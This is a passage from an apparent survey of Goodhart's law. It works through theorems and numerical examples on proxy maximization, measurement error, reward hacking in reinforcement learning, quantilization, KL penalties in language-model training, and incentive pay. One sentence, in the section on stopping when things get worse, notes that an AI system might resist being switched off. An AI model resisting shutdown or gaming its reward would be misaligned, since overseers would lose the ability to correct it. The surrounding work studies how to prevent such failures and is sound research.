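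All of these results describe where maximization ends but not how long it takes to get there, so a proxy could do good for years first. Neth points out that a result about the short run would need assumptions about the agent's path, which the model leaves open. He expects the problem to be more serious for AI systems because developers train them with strong optimization and may deploy them widely.

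### A second measure and a third feature

With only two features, a second measure would complete the proxy, so a third feature is needed to show how an extra measure affects a proxy that is still incomplete. The following three-feature illustration does not come from Neth's paper. The goal is x + y + z, each feature has a floor of 0, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 20. The proxy is the sum of the features the regulator measures.

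| Features measured | Final state (x, y, z) | Value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| x | (4.17, 0, 0) | 4.17 |
| x and y | (3.25, 3.25, 0) | 6.50 |
| x, y and z | (2.74, 2.74, 2.74) | 8.21 |

Adding the second measure closes about 58% of the gap between the single-measure result and the optimum, but the third feature still falls to zero. If the regulator started from (2, 2, 2), a total of 6, using one measure would lower the total and using two would raise it. From (2.5, 2.5, 2.5), a total of 7.5, even two measures would lower it.

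Adding the second measure raises the goal by 2.33 units, and adding the third raises it by another 1.71, so each is worth adding if doing so uses up no more of the goal than it gains. These gains depend heavily on the floors. If z could fall to −10, measuring only x and y would give a total of about −3.36, and the third measure would add far more than the second did.

The example also shows that Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Suppose the regulator starts from (2, 2, 2) and measures only x. With z at zero, the total can still reach 6.50, which is higher than the starting total of 6, and the same is true with y at zero. Actual Balance therefore fails. But maximizing x drives both y and z to zero, and the total falls to 4.17. A regulator that considered each omitted feature separately might conclude that losing either one was acceptable and overlook the harm from losing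 both.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

A proxy that includes every feature would avoid this kind of neglect, but it could still give the features the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines proxies that rise with every feature the goal includes but trade them off differently. Maximizing such a proxy always leads to a state where no feature can be increased without reducing another. But some proxy of this type will lead to the state that is worst for the goal among all of those. In the paper's example, a restaurant's purchasing system maximizes a proxy that rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

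Their theorem shows that such proxies exist, but not that a regulator is likely to pick one. In Neth's two-feature example, a proxy that gave x three times the weight of y would lead to about (3.91, 2.32), with a total of 6.23 instead of 6.64. Y would fall to zero only if the proxy gave x at least 19 times the weight of y. Rough weights on a complete list of features would do much less damage here than leaving a feature out, because costs rise steeply as a feature grows. Where costs rise in proportion, even a small error in the weights can move all the resources to one feature.

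A stricter requirement is that the proxy can never rise while the goal falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls such a proxy unhackable. The paper deals with policies, which are rules for how an agent acts in every situation. If the agent can choose any policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the goal does and useless ones that score all policies the same. The same result holds if the agent is limited to policies that score well on the proxy.

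The result is more encouraging when the agent has only a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains, in a corrected restatement of the theorem, that apart from some special arrangements there is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a copy of the goal's ranking. For example, if a school had only three teaching plans to choose from, a pass mark that the best plan meets and the other two fail would never reward a change for the worse. This gives some support to simplifying a system by restricting what agents can do, but the regulator has to know which plan is best before it can set the pass mark.

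The amount of information about the goal that a fixed proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to maximize it safely can be enormous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on this amount, which is the product of two quantities. One reflects how many bits it takes to identify a safe outcome, and the other reflects how many safe outcomes a contingency plan must list, because many of them will turn out to be unattainable.

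In the simplest version of Marklund and colleagues' model, outcomes are either safe or unsafe. Suppose that one in a thousand is safe, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and that the regulator wants at least an even chance of a safe result. The proxy must then contain at least 4 million bits, which is only about half a megabyte. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, however, they suppose that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

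Their calculation also assumes that learning about one outcome gives no information about the others or, in an extended version, about outcomes outside the same cluster. A regulator that could generalize from a few principles might need to specify far less. Still, the calculation is a reason to doubt that a regulator could solve the problem just by writing a longer list of measures.

### Obeying the axioms of rational choice

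Neth describes the regulator as facing a dilemma, because a function that captured everything of value would be too complicated to write down, but one simple enough to write down is liable to fail. He considers several ways out.

One option is to stop writing down functions. A regulator might instead follow the axioms of rational choice, which are rules for keeping preferences consistent, since consistent choices already amount to maximizing a single number.

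Keeping preferences consistent requires no knowledge of the goal, so it doesn't protect against proxy failure. An official in Hanoi who always preferred more rat tails to fewer would have satisfied the axioms. The regulator also needs the right preferences, and specifying those over all possible states is as hard as specifying the function, because each can be derived from the other.

### Changing the proxy

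Another way out is to replace the proxy before it does much harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the rate at which the goal rises with it, divided by the rate at which the cost rises: (∂u/∂sᵢ)/(∂c/∂sᵢ). This is the extra value from spending one more unit of resources on that feature. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, y is four times as sensitive as x, so the regulator should move resources to y. The sensitivities are equal at the best state.

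Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a regulator can reach the best feasible state if it always measures the most sensitive and the least sensitive feature, and if the agent keeps all the others constant in the meantime. Their proof assumes Compactness, along with smooth functions and diminishing returns. The three-feature example shows how this works. Suppose the starting state is (3, 2, 1), with a total of 6:

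| Measured | Held constant | New state (x, y, z) | Value of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and z | y | (3, 2, 3) | 8.00 |
| x and y | z | (2.58, 2.58, 3) | 8.17 |
| x and z | y | (2.81, 2.58, 2.81) | 8.20 |

After three rounds with only two measures at a time, the total nearly reaches the optimum of 8.21. A fixed pair of measures gave 6.50.

Most of the benefit comes from holding the unmeasured feature constant. If the agent could cut that feature and had time to finish maximizing in each round, every round would end with two features at 3.25 and one at zero, for a total of 6.50. The rotation would change only which feature was at zero. Switching earlier could leave the features more balanced, but the regulator would need to know when to switch.

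Holding omitted features constant helps even without rotation. In the two-feature example, an agent that had to keep y at its starting value would raise the total from 4 to 6 starting from (2, 2), and from 6 to about 6.58 starting from (3, 3). With y fixed, any gain in the proxy would be an equal gain in the goal. But someone has to enforce this constraint on features that nobody measures, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge would be hard to do reliably.

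A weaker result holds for an agent that may cut features the proxy omits but wastes nothing, putting everything it saves into measured features. If the regulator measures the most sensitive features and updates the list often enough, each small step makes progress toward the goal. The process can stall before reaching the optimum, when an omitted feature becomes as sensitive as the measured ones. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because it could destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy.

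Neth objects that the regulator must be able to measure every feature, since any of them may be needed next, and must know how much each contributes to the goal. A regulator who knew that much would have little need for a proxy. The objection is weaker when the regulator can inspect everything occasionally but not all the time. A government could inspect every aspect of a school once every few years and use the results to decide which two or three to measure in between. It would still need some way to stop the school from neglecting the rest until the next inspection.

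### Using a set of proxies

A regulator could also use several proxies and require the agent to do well on all of them, as some machine learning researchers do. It would need to know that the proxies together covered every feature that mattered, but not how sensitive each feature was.

Combining the scores differently does not protect a feature that none of them measures. Paying according to the lowest score can make it unprofitable to game a single measure. But in the three-feature example, an agent that maximized the lower of x and y would still leave the unmeasured third feature at zero, ending at (3.25, 3.25, 0), the same state as an agent that maximized their sum.

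### Stopping when things get worse

The remedy Neth finds most plausible requires less knowledge. The regulator builds the best proxy it can, lets the agent maximize it, stops the agent when performance on the true goal starts to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. He calls this "chill optimization". It is similar to early stopping in reinforcement learning, where developers end training before the program has fully maximized its reward.

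The benefit of stopping the agent in time can be large. Suppose that in the two-feature example the agent uses up any spare resources before it starts to cut y. From (2, 2), x rises to 4 and the total to 6. The agent then trades y for x, and the total falls to 4.25. A regulator that compared only the beginning and the end would see a gain of 0.25, while one that stopped the agent at the peak would gain 2, eight times as much.

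Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when the regulator can communicate very little about its goal, optimizing some proxy by some limited amount does better than acting without information. This requires only that some of the agent's default policies are better than others. The theorem does not identify the right amount of optimization, so the regulator still has to judge when to stop.

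To stop at the right time, the regulator must know whether the goal is rising or falling, though not by how much. This can be difficult if important features are hard to observe or if the damage comes late. The German foresters who planted spruce would have seen no reason to stop after their excellent first crop. The regulator also needs to know why the goal is falling. A school's results may decline because of a bad measure or because a local factory closed, and abandoning the measure would help only in the first case. Stopping also doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the goal may start to fall as soon as the agent begins.

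Finally, the regulator has to be able to stop. Laws and institutions may keep a failing target in place, and Neth notes that an AI system might resist being switched off. The model leaves out such resistance because it has no strategic agents. Such agents could also exploit the other remedies. For example, a regulator that follows sensitivities will start rewarding a feature once it becomes scarce. If it rewards improvement, a school that foresees this can let attendance slip until the regulator adds it to the list, then collect the reward for restoring it.

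## Theorems about measurement error and strong selection

In the models of omitted features, every rise in the proxy is a real gain in something. Real scores also contain error, as when a pupil makes lucky guesses or an applicant interviews better than she works. Another group of theorems therefore treats the proxy as the goal plus an error and describes how the goal changes as the regulator selects more strictly.

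The regulator sees each candidate's score M = G + X, where G is the candidate's value to the goal and X is the measurement error. A positive error makes a candidate look better than it is. The regulator either accepts every candidate that scores above a cut-off m or takes the top scorer from a pool. Selection becomes stronger as m rises or the pool grows.

### Well-behaved error

Suppose that G and X are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As with a test score that is half skill and half luck, a candidate who scores m then has an expected goal value of m/2. Stricter selection therefore always raises the expected goal value.

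The score becomes worse at ranking the candidates who pass. The correlation between score and goal is 0.71 across the whole pool, but about 0.23 among the 1 in 5,000 candidates who score above 5, because their scores bunch just above the cut-off while their goal values still vary widely. Yet the average goal value in this group is about 2.7. A regulator that looked only at the correlation might abandon the measure just when it was selecting the best candidates.

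If the error is independent of the goal, selecting on the score can't produce a worse expected goal value than picking at random, whatever the shape of the error. This is because a candidate with a higher goal value is always at least as likely to pass the cut-off as one with a lower value. But very strict selection can still produce a worse expected goal value than moderate selection.

### Heavy-tailed error

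The benefit of strict selection depends on how quickly large errors become rare. With standard normal error and a cut-off of 5, a candidate whose goal value is 1 is about 110 times as likely to pass as one whose goal value is 0, and this advantage grows as the cut-off rises. If the error instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the advantage is a factor of 2.7 at every cut-off above 1, so raising the cut-off further does not increase the share of better candidates among those who pass.

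An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose this chance follows a power law and falls as 1/x³. At a cut-off of 1,000, one extra point on the goal makes a candidate only 0.3% more likely to pass. Almost all the candidates who pass do so because of a very large error, and they score close to average on the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classified such cases by the correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates. They called the failure weak if the correlation approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, looked at the expected goal as well. In their terms, failure is benign if the correlation fades but the goal still heads for its maximum, weak if the goal stays below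 some level short of its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The two classifications give different labels to the same case:

| Independent error, with a standard normal goal | Expected goal as the cut-off rises | Label by correlation (2024) | Label by expected goal (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Exponential, mean 1 | Levels off at 1 | Weak | Weak |
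| Power law | Rises, then falls back to 0 | Strong | Weak |

Under a power law, the correlation between goal and score turns negative among candidates who pass the cut-off, because worse candidates need larger errors to pass and larger errors tend to overshoot by more. With one such law, errors above a given level exceed it by half that level on average. If the cut-off is 10, a candidate with a goal value of 0 needs an error above 10, and those who pass score 15 on average. A candidate with a goal value of 1 needs an error above only 9, and those who pass score 14.5 on average.

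Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give exact conditions for the two extremes. In both, G and X are independent and G has a finite mean. The expected goal rises without limit if G has no upper bound and

*P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.*

It falls back to the average of the unselected pool if, for some p > 1,

*tᵖ P(G > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞,*

and X is subexponential. This last property is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them alone almost certainly accounts for it.

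El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how strictly a regulator can safely select. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9 across the pool, the regulator should select roughly the top half or more. With a correlation of 0.99, it can select as few as the top 14%, and selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures come from a case where the goal has a maximum and the error follows a power law. When the goal also had a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the error's, the harm began at a selection rate of about one in four million, whereas the rule of thumb would have put it near one in 256. If the goal has the thicker tail, the score becomes a better guide as selection tightens. A regulator therefore can't decide how strict to be from the correlation across the whole pool unless it also knows something about the extremes.

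### A rare trick

Moderate selection can beat strong selection, as in the following example. The variables are again independent standard normals, but one candidate in 1,000 has a trick that adds 10 to the score and nothing to the goal. The regulator picks the candidate with the highest score.

| Candidates | Chance that someone has the trick | Expected goal without the trick | Expected goal with the trick |
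|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 2.72 | 1.06 |

With 10 candidates, the trick hardly matters because probably nobody has it. With 1,000, somebody probably does, and that person almost always wins despite having an average goal. The regulator does best with 100 to 200 candidates, and does worse with 1,000 than with 10.

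The expected goal recovers slightly at 10,000 candidates because about ten of them have the trick, and the regulator picks the best scorer among them. With a million candidates, the expected goal would be about 2.3, the same as with 1,000 candidates if nobody had the trick.

This error has a light tail, since the trick never adds more than 10 points. By Kwa and colleagues' theorem, the goal must therefore eventually rise without limit as selection gets stronger. But the theorem describes only the limit, so it doesn't rule out a large loss for an employer with 1,000 applicants, or at the selection strengths that regulators use. If there were also rarer tricks worth 100 points and still rarer ones worth 1,000, the goal could fall again after each recovery, and the error would start to resemble a heavy-tailed one.

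The example also assumes that the share of candidates with the trick stays constant. If the trick spread to one in 100 candidates, picking from 100 candidates would give an expected goal of about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption. Weaker schools may drill hardest for a test, which would make the error largest where the goal is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption for normal distributions. If G has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, then for high cut-offs the expected goal is approximately

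*m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).*

With independent standard normals this gives m/2, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to vary more than the error (a > b), which guarantees that a + c is positive and that stricter selection helps. Without this condition, stricter selection can make the goal worse even when the distributions are normal. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, so each extra point of score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point on average.

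The amount of noise can also depend on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is standard normal and only candidates with goals between −1 and 1 have any error, which has mean 0 and variance 4. At high cut-offs, nearly everyone who passes comes from this noisy group. The paper gives the limit of the expected goal as 0, but it should be 1, because noisy candidates with goals near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. Either way, the expected goal does not keep rising with the cut-off, even though all the errors have light tails. If only candidates with goals between −2 and −1 had errors, the limit would be −1, which is worse than picking at random.

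If the error has heavy tails and depends on the goal, raising the cut-off can lower the expected goal without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where this happens even though the error has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal, because its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. A regulator that checked only the error's mean and variance would miss the problem.

A thicker tail isn't always worse, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a heavy-tailed example in which low values of the goal tend to come with large errors. As the cut-off m rises, the expected goal falls to zero in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the cut-off divides the expected goal by 4 if b is 3 and by 16 if b is 5.

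El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user comes to prefer whatever the algorithm has shown. The measure underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, but the setting with the highest measure scored 986. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real platforms.

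### Is harm the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that regulators should expect the harmful case when developers train general-purpose AI systems. They identify two sources of error: developers cannot write down everything they want, and training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies even what they did write down. Because nobody can tell in advance where further optimization starts to do harm, Maier et al. call for limiting it, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent.

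The argument assumes that the error probably has a thicker tail than the goal, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves unconstrained. This makes large errors possible, but it doesn't establish how quickly they become rare. Many small, independent errors add up to something close to a bell curve, which has a light tail. A few unbounded loopholes would be more worrying. The theorems behind the argument also cover only particular families of distributions, which is an acknowledged limitation, and a heavy-tailed error does not push the goal below the unselected average unless the error also depends on the goal.

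As with Goldilocks' Law, nobody knows where to set the limit, and a wide safety margin would give up an unknown amount of useful optimization.

Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about limits without assuming anything about tails. They compare an agent that acts at random with one that skilfully maximizes a fixed proxy for outcomes. In their example of a coding agent at an electricity company, random changes are unlikely to do much damage because even getting a change accepted takes skill, so the danger comes from a competent agent. Their results cover proxies that score outcomes, so they don't apply to systems trained to imitate human actions.

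### Proxies that no agent can game

An unhackable proxy, which never rises while the goal falls, would be safe at any selection strength. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the proxy while lowering the goal. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

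Rough weights can be safe too. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points and the proxy weights them equally. The attic and the bedroom together are worth more than the kitchen, so the proxy correctly ranks the pair higher. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same ranking is wrong.

These safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. One of them leaves out the kitchen. A robot that always cleans just the attic earns 1 point on both that proxy and the goal. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the goal, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Because of random policies like this one, no proxy is unhackable when an agent can choose any policy, except useless proxies and those that rank policies exactly as the goal does.

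The standard is very strict, as the paper concedes. A single wrong comparison makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or the agent would never encounter the policies being compared. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and co-authors. This definition covers only proxies that correlate with the goal under some reference policy, and counts one as hackable if maximizing it does worse on the goal than the reference policy. The paper proves that proxies repaired by its method are not hackable in this sense. The looser definition is closer to what a regulator usually needs to know.

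### The critical angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why some imperfect proxies fail and others do not. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding what it does. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the program takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The paper represents the goal and the proxy as arrows, each pointing in the direction in which that quantity increases fastest.

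While the policy is inside the solid, training moves it along the proxy's arrow, and the goal rises as long as the angle between that arrow and the goal's arrow is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a wall, it slides along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, even if that direction lowers the goal.

A two-dimensional example shows where the critical angle comes from. Let the goal be x + y, with x and y at least 0, y at most 4, and 2x + y at most 8. Training starts at (1, 2), where the goal is 3.

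| Proxy | Angle from the goal | Where training meets the wall | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 45° | (3, 2), goal 5 | (4, 0), goal 4 |
| 3x + 2y | 11° | (2.5, 3), goal 5.5 | (2, 4), goal 6 |

Training on either proxy improves the goal at first. At the constraint line 2x + y = 8, training on the first proxy turns towards lower y, and training on the second turns towards higher y. The direction of the turn switches when the proxy's gradient is perpendicular to the line. This happens for the proxy 2x + y, whose gradient is about 18 degrees from the goal's. Near this angle, a small change in the proxy can send training to the opposite corner.

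Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small artificial worlds, rewards and settings, and found that the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. This figure depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it is not an estimate for real systems, but it shows that an imperfect proxy need not fail even when a program maximizes it.

They also derived a rule for when to stop training. The regulator needs an upper bound, θ, on the angle between proxy and goal, and stops when the gain in the proxy, per unit of distance the policy moves, falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. Beyond that point, some goal within angle θ of the proxy would start to fall.

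Suppose the regulator in the example knows the exact angle. For both proxies, the gain along the wall is 0.45 per unit and the threshold is 0.71, so training stops at the wall. Stopping there saves a point of the true goal with the first proxy but gives up half a point with the second, because the regulator cannot tell whether the true goal lies on the safe or the dangerous side of the proxy's arrow.

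The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the goal. The rule doesn't require measuring the goal during training, whereas waiting for the goal to fall does. It does require a reliable value of θ, which might come from asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection.

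### Picking at random from the top

Another approach limits selection directly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes quantilization, a method by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The regulator starts with a baseline distribution of actions, such as what people would normally do, and ranks the actions by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction q, instead of taking the highest-ranked action.

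Choosing at random from the top fraction q of a baseline distribution of actions, ranked by the proxy, makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. If hidden harm is never negative, the expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. That limit is 10 times the baseline's when q is 10%, and 100 times when q is 1%.

In the trick example, with a very large pool, picking at random from the top gives these results:

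| Fraction drawn from | Chance of picking someone with the trick | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.23 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 1.72 |
| Top 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 0.02 |

The middle row beats every result from picking the top scorer in the example with the trick. But reducing the fraction from 1% to 0.1% removes almost all of the gain. A regulator that didn't know roughly how common the trick was could easily choose the wrong fraction.

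*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the conditions for the guarantee. Suppose U is the proxy, and the hidden part of the goal is never positive and averages at least −k under the baseline. Then the expected value of the goal is at least the expected value of U minus k/q, and no other strategy gives a better guarantee under the same limit on departures from the baseline. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that teachers may forget to mention some mistakes, but shouldn't leave out those they often make themselves.

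The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, and only copying the baseline is then safe. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but there is a limit to how bad it can be, either copying or full optimization gives the best guarantee, and quantilization does worse.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games. In all three, they did better on the true goal than programs that fully optimized the proxy. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one, a hopping robot task where the guarantee did not apply, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. Imitation did somewhat better in the other two.

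Repeated choices weaken the protection. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, it can make a particular harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under the baseline. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, using an assumption about how harm arises, and gives an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. The regulator still has to choose a safe baseline.

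### Penalties for straying from a baseline

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. They train the model to produce answers that a reward model, a program fitted to human judgements, scores highly, but they subtract from the score a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original.

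Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely when the reward has a heavy tail under the original model. A model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the original. Suppose the original model's chance of producing an answer that scores above t is 1/t³. The chance of an answer above 1,000 is then one in a billion. Raising that chance to one in 100 adds at least 10 to the average reward and increases the divergence by about 0.15 units. Raising the chance of an answer above one million to one in 100,000 can add just as much reward, but increases the divergence by only about 0.0003 units. If these answers score highly because of error, the model looks far better although its usual behaviour hardly changes.

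Quantilization would rule out raising the probability of these answers from one in a billion to one in 100. That change makes them ten million times as likely, while picking from the top 1% can make an answer at most 100 times as likely. The KL penalty restricts only the average departure from the baseline, so it permits an enormous increase in the probability of a very rare answer.

The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous. When they searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required over 13 units of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny part of the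 possible text.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, the goal rises without limit as the penalty shrinks. In experiments with language models, however, true quality has fallen under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal, in which case light tails do not guarantee that the goal will keep rising.

Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it could also remove information. Profits from share trading really are heavy-tailed, for example, and a trading program with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

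## Economic models of agents who respond to the measure

When a school announces that teachers' pay will depend on test scores, teachers change how they teach, and the error in the scores changes too. The theorems about measurement error leave out this response because they take the error as given. Economists study it with principal–agent models. A principal (the regulator) hires an agent whose effort she can't observe and pays him according to something she can measure. The agent knows the rule and chooses the effort that suits him best, and the principal chooses the rule with his response in mind.

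The employer has to offer the agent enough to make the job worth taking, so she pays for all of his effort, including effort spent gaming the measure. Economists therefore usually judge a pay rule by its surplus, which is the value of the work minus the agent's cost of doing it. If luck affects the measure and the agent dislikes risk, the extra pay he needs for bearing that risk also reduces the surplus.

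### Why a flat wage can be best

Models with a single task implied that performance pay should be far more common than it is. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained its rarity by modeling jobs with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure. A bonus then affects how the agent divides his attention among tasks as well as how hard he works. They discussed a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, in which critics argued that a fixed wage would be better than a bonus tied to the few skills tests can measure.

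Suppose a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and does not mind how she divides them. The school needs her to teach both basic skills and curiosity, and the value of her work is the square root of the product of the hours she spends on each. The school asks for 20 hours of each and gets a value of 20. If it adds even a small bonus for basic skills, she forgoes some of that bonus with every hour she spends on curiosity, so she moves all her time to basic skills. The value then falls to zero, even if she works 50 hours because of the bonus.

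Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. They proved that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best linear pay rule is a fixed fee, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

The result is this extreme because each hour on one task replaces exactly an hour on the other. In a more general version of the model, ignoring risk, the best pay rate for measured work equals its value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the two kinds of work are equally valuable and each extra hour of measured work displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the school should pay half the value of an hour of measured work. If teaching basic skills makes the other teaching easier, so that each hour on basic skills leads to an extra half hour of other teaching, the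 school should pay one and a half times the hour's value.

All of this depends on agents doing some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. If teachers on a flat salary never encouraged curiosity, a bonus for test scores could not draw effort away from it.

An employer can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. A school might have different teachers for basic skills and for higher-level thinking. Dividing the work this way doesn't help when gaming and honest work belong to the same task, as drilling and teaching arithmetic do.

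Ownership can help too. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a franchisee owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason not to ruin it to raise this month's sales. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus would have much less reason to protect it. This gives some support to Moldoveanu's suggestion to pay agents partly in shares. The restaurant figures fit the theory, but other researchers had already reported them, so they are weaker evidence than a prediction that later came true.

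### Distortion as an angle

A bonus can also waste effort without displacing anything. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the principal's objective will not in general produce the best possible effort, even from an agent who does not mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. If each mix of actions is drawn as an arrow, distortion is the angle between the mix that raises the goal fastest and the mix that raises the measure fastest.

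Suppose a teacher can teach, drill for the test or build character. A unit of teaching adds one point to both the goal and the test score, a unit of drilling adds one point only to the score, and a unit of character building adds one point only to the goal. The goal's arrow is then (1, 0, 1) and the test's is (1, 1, 0). The burden of effort on the teacher is half the sum of the squares of the three amounts, so each extra unit of an action adds more burden than the one before.

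If the school pays b for each point on the test, the teacher supplies b units of teaching and b units of drilling, because further effort would cost her more than it earns. The value of her work is b and its cost is b², so the surplus is b − b².

| Basis of pay | Teaching | Drilling | Character | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
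| Test, b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Test, b = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| The goal itself, at a rate of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best pay rate on the test is a half, which yields a quarter of the possible surplus. In this kind of model, the largest share that a single noise-free measure can achieve is the square of the cosine of the angle. The angle here is 60 degrees, whose cosine is a half. At 30 degrees the regulator could get 75% of the possible surplus, and at 90 degrees nothing. Karwowski and colleagues used the same kind of angle for reinforcement learning, but the damage in their work came from limits on what the program could do rather than from the cost of effort, as it does here.

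The value of the teacher's work rises with the pay rate, and at a rate of 2 it is as high as if the school could reward the goal directly. A school that looked only at results would think the scheme was working. The loss is in the salary the school must pay to keep a teacher who spends half her effort on drilling. A government that could raise the stakes without raising salaries would impose that loss on teachers and might never notice it.

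A regulator might still prefer the distorted test because of risk, Baker's other quantity. A measure based on how pupils fare as adults could follow the goal closely, but luck would affect it heavily. In the example, an undistorted measure yields a surplus of at most 2/(2 + s), where s is the teacher's aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of the luck. This drops below 0.25, the most the test can achieve, only when s exceeds 6, so the undistorted measure can be quite noisy and still be the better choice.

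### When another measure helps

If the school can also observe how much a teacher drills, it can deduct from her pay whatever each unit of drilling adds through the test, so that only teaching raises her pay. The surplus is then b − b²/2, which peaks at 0.5 when b is 1. This is twice the best surplus with the test alone, but only half the possible surplus, because neither measure captures character.

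The second measure can help even if it can be gamed too. Suppose a unit of teaching adds two points on another test and a unit of drilling adds one. Used alone, this test would give a surplus of at most 0.4. But if the school pays 1 for each point on this test and deducts 1 for each point on the original one, a unit of teaching earns 1, a unit of drilling earns nothing, and the surplus again reaches 0.5.

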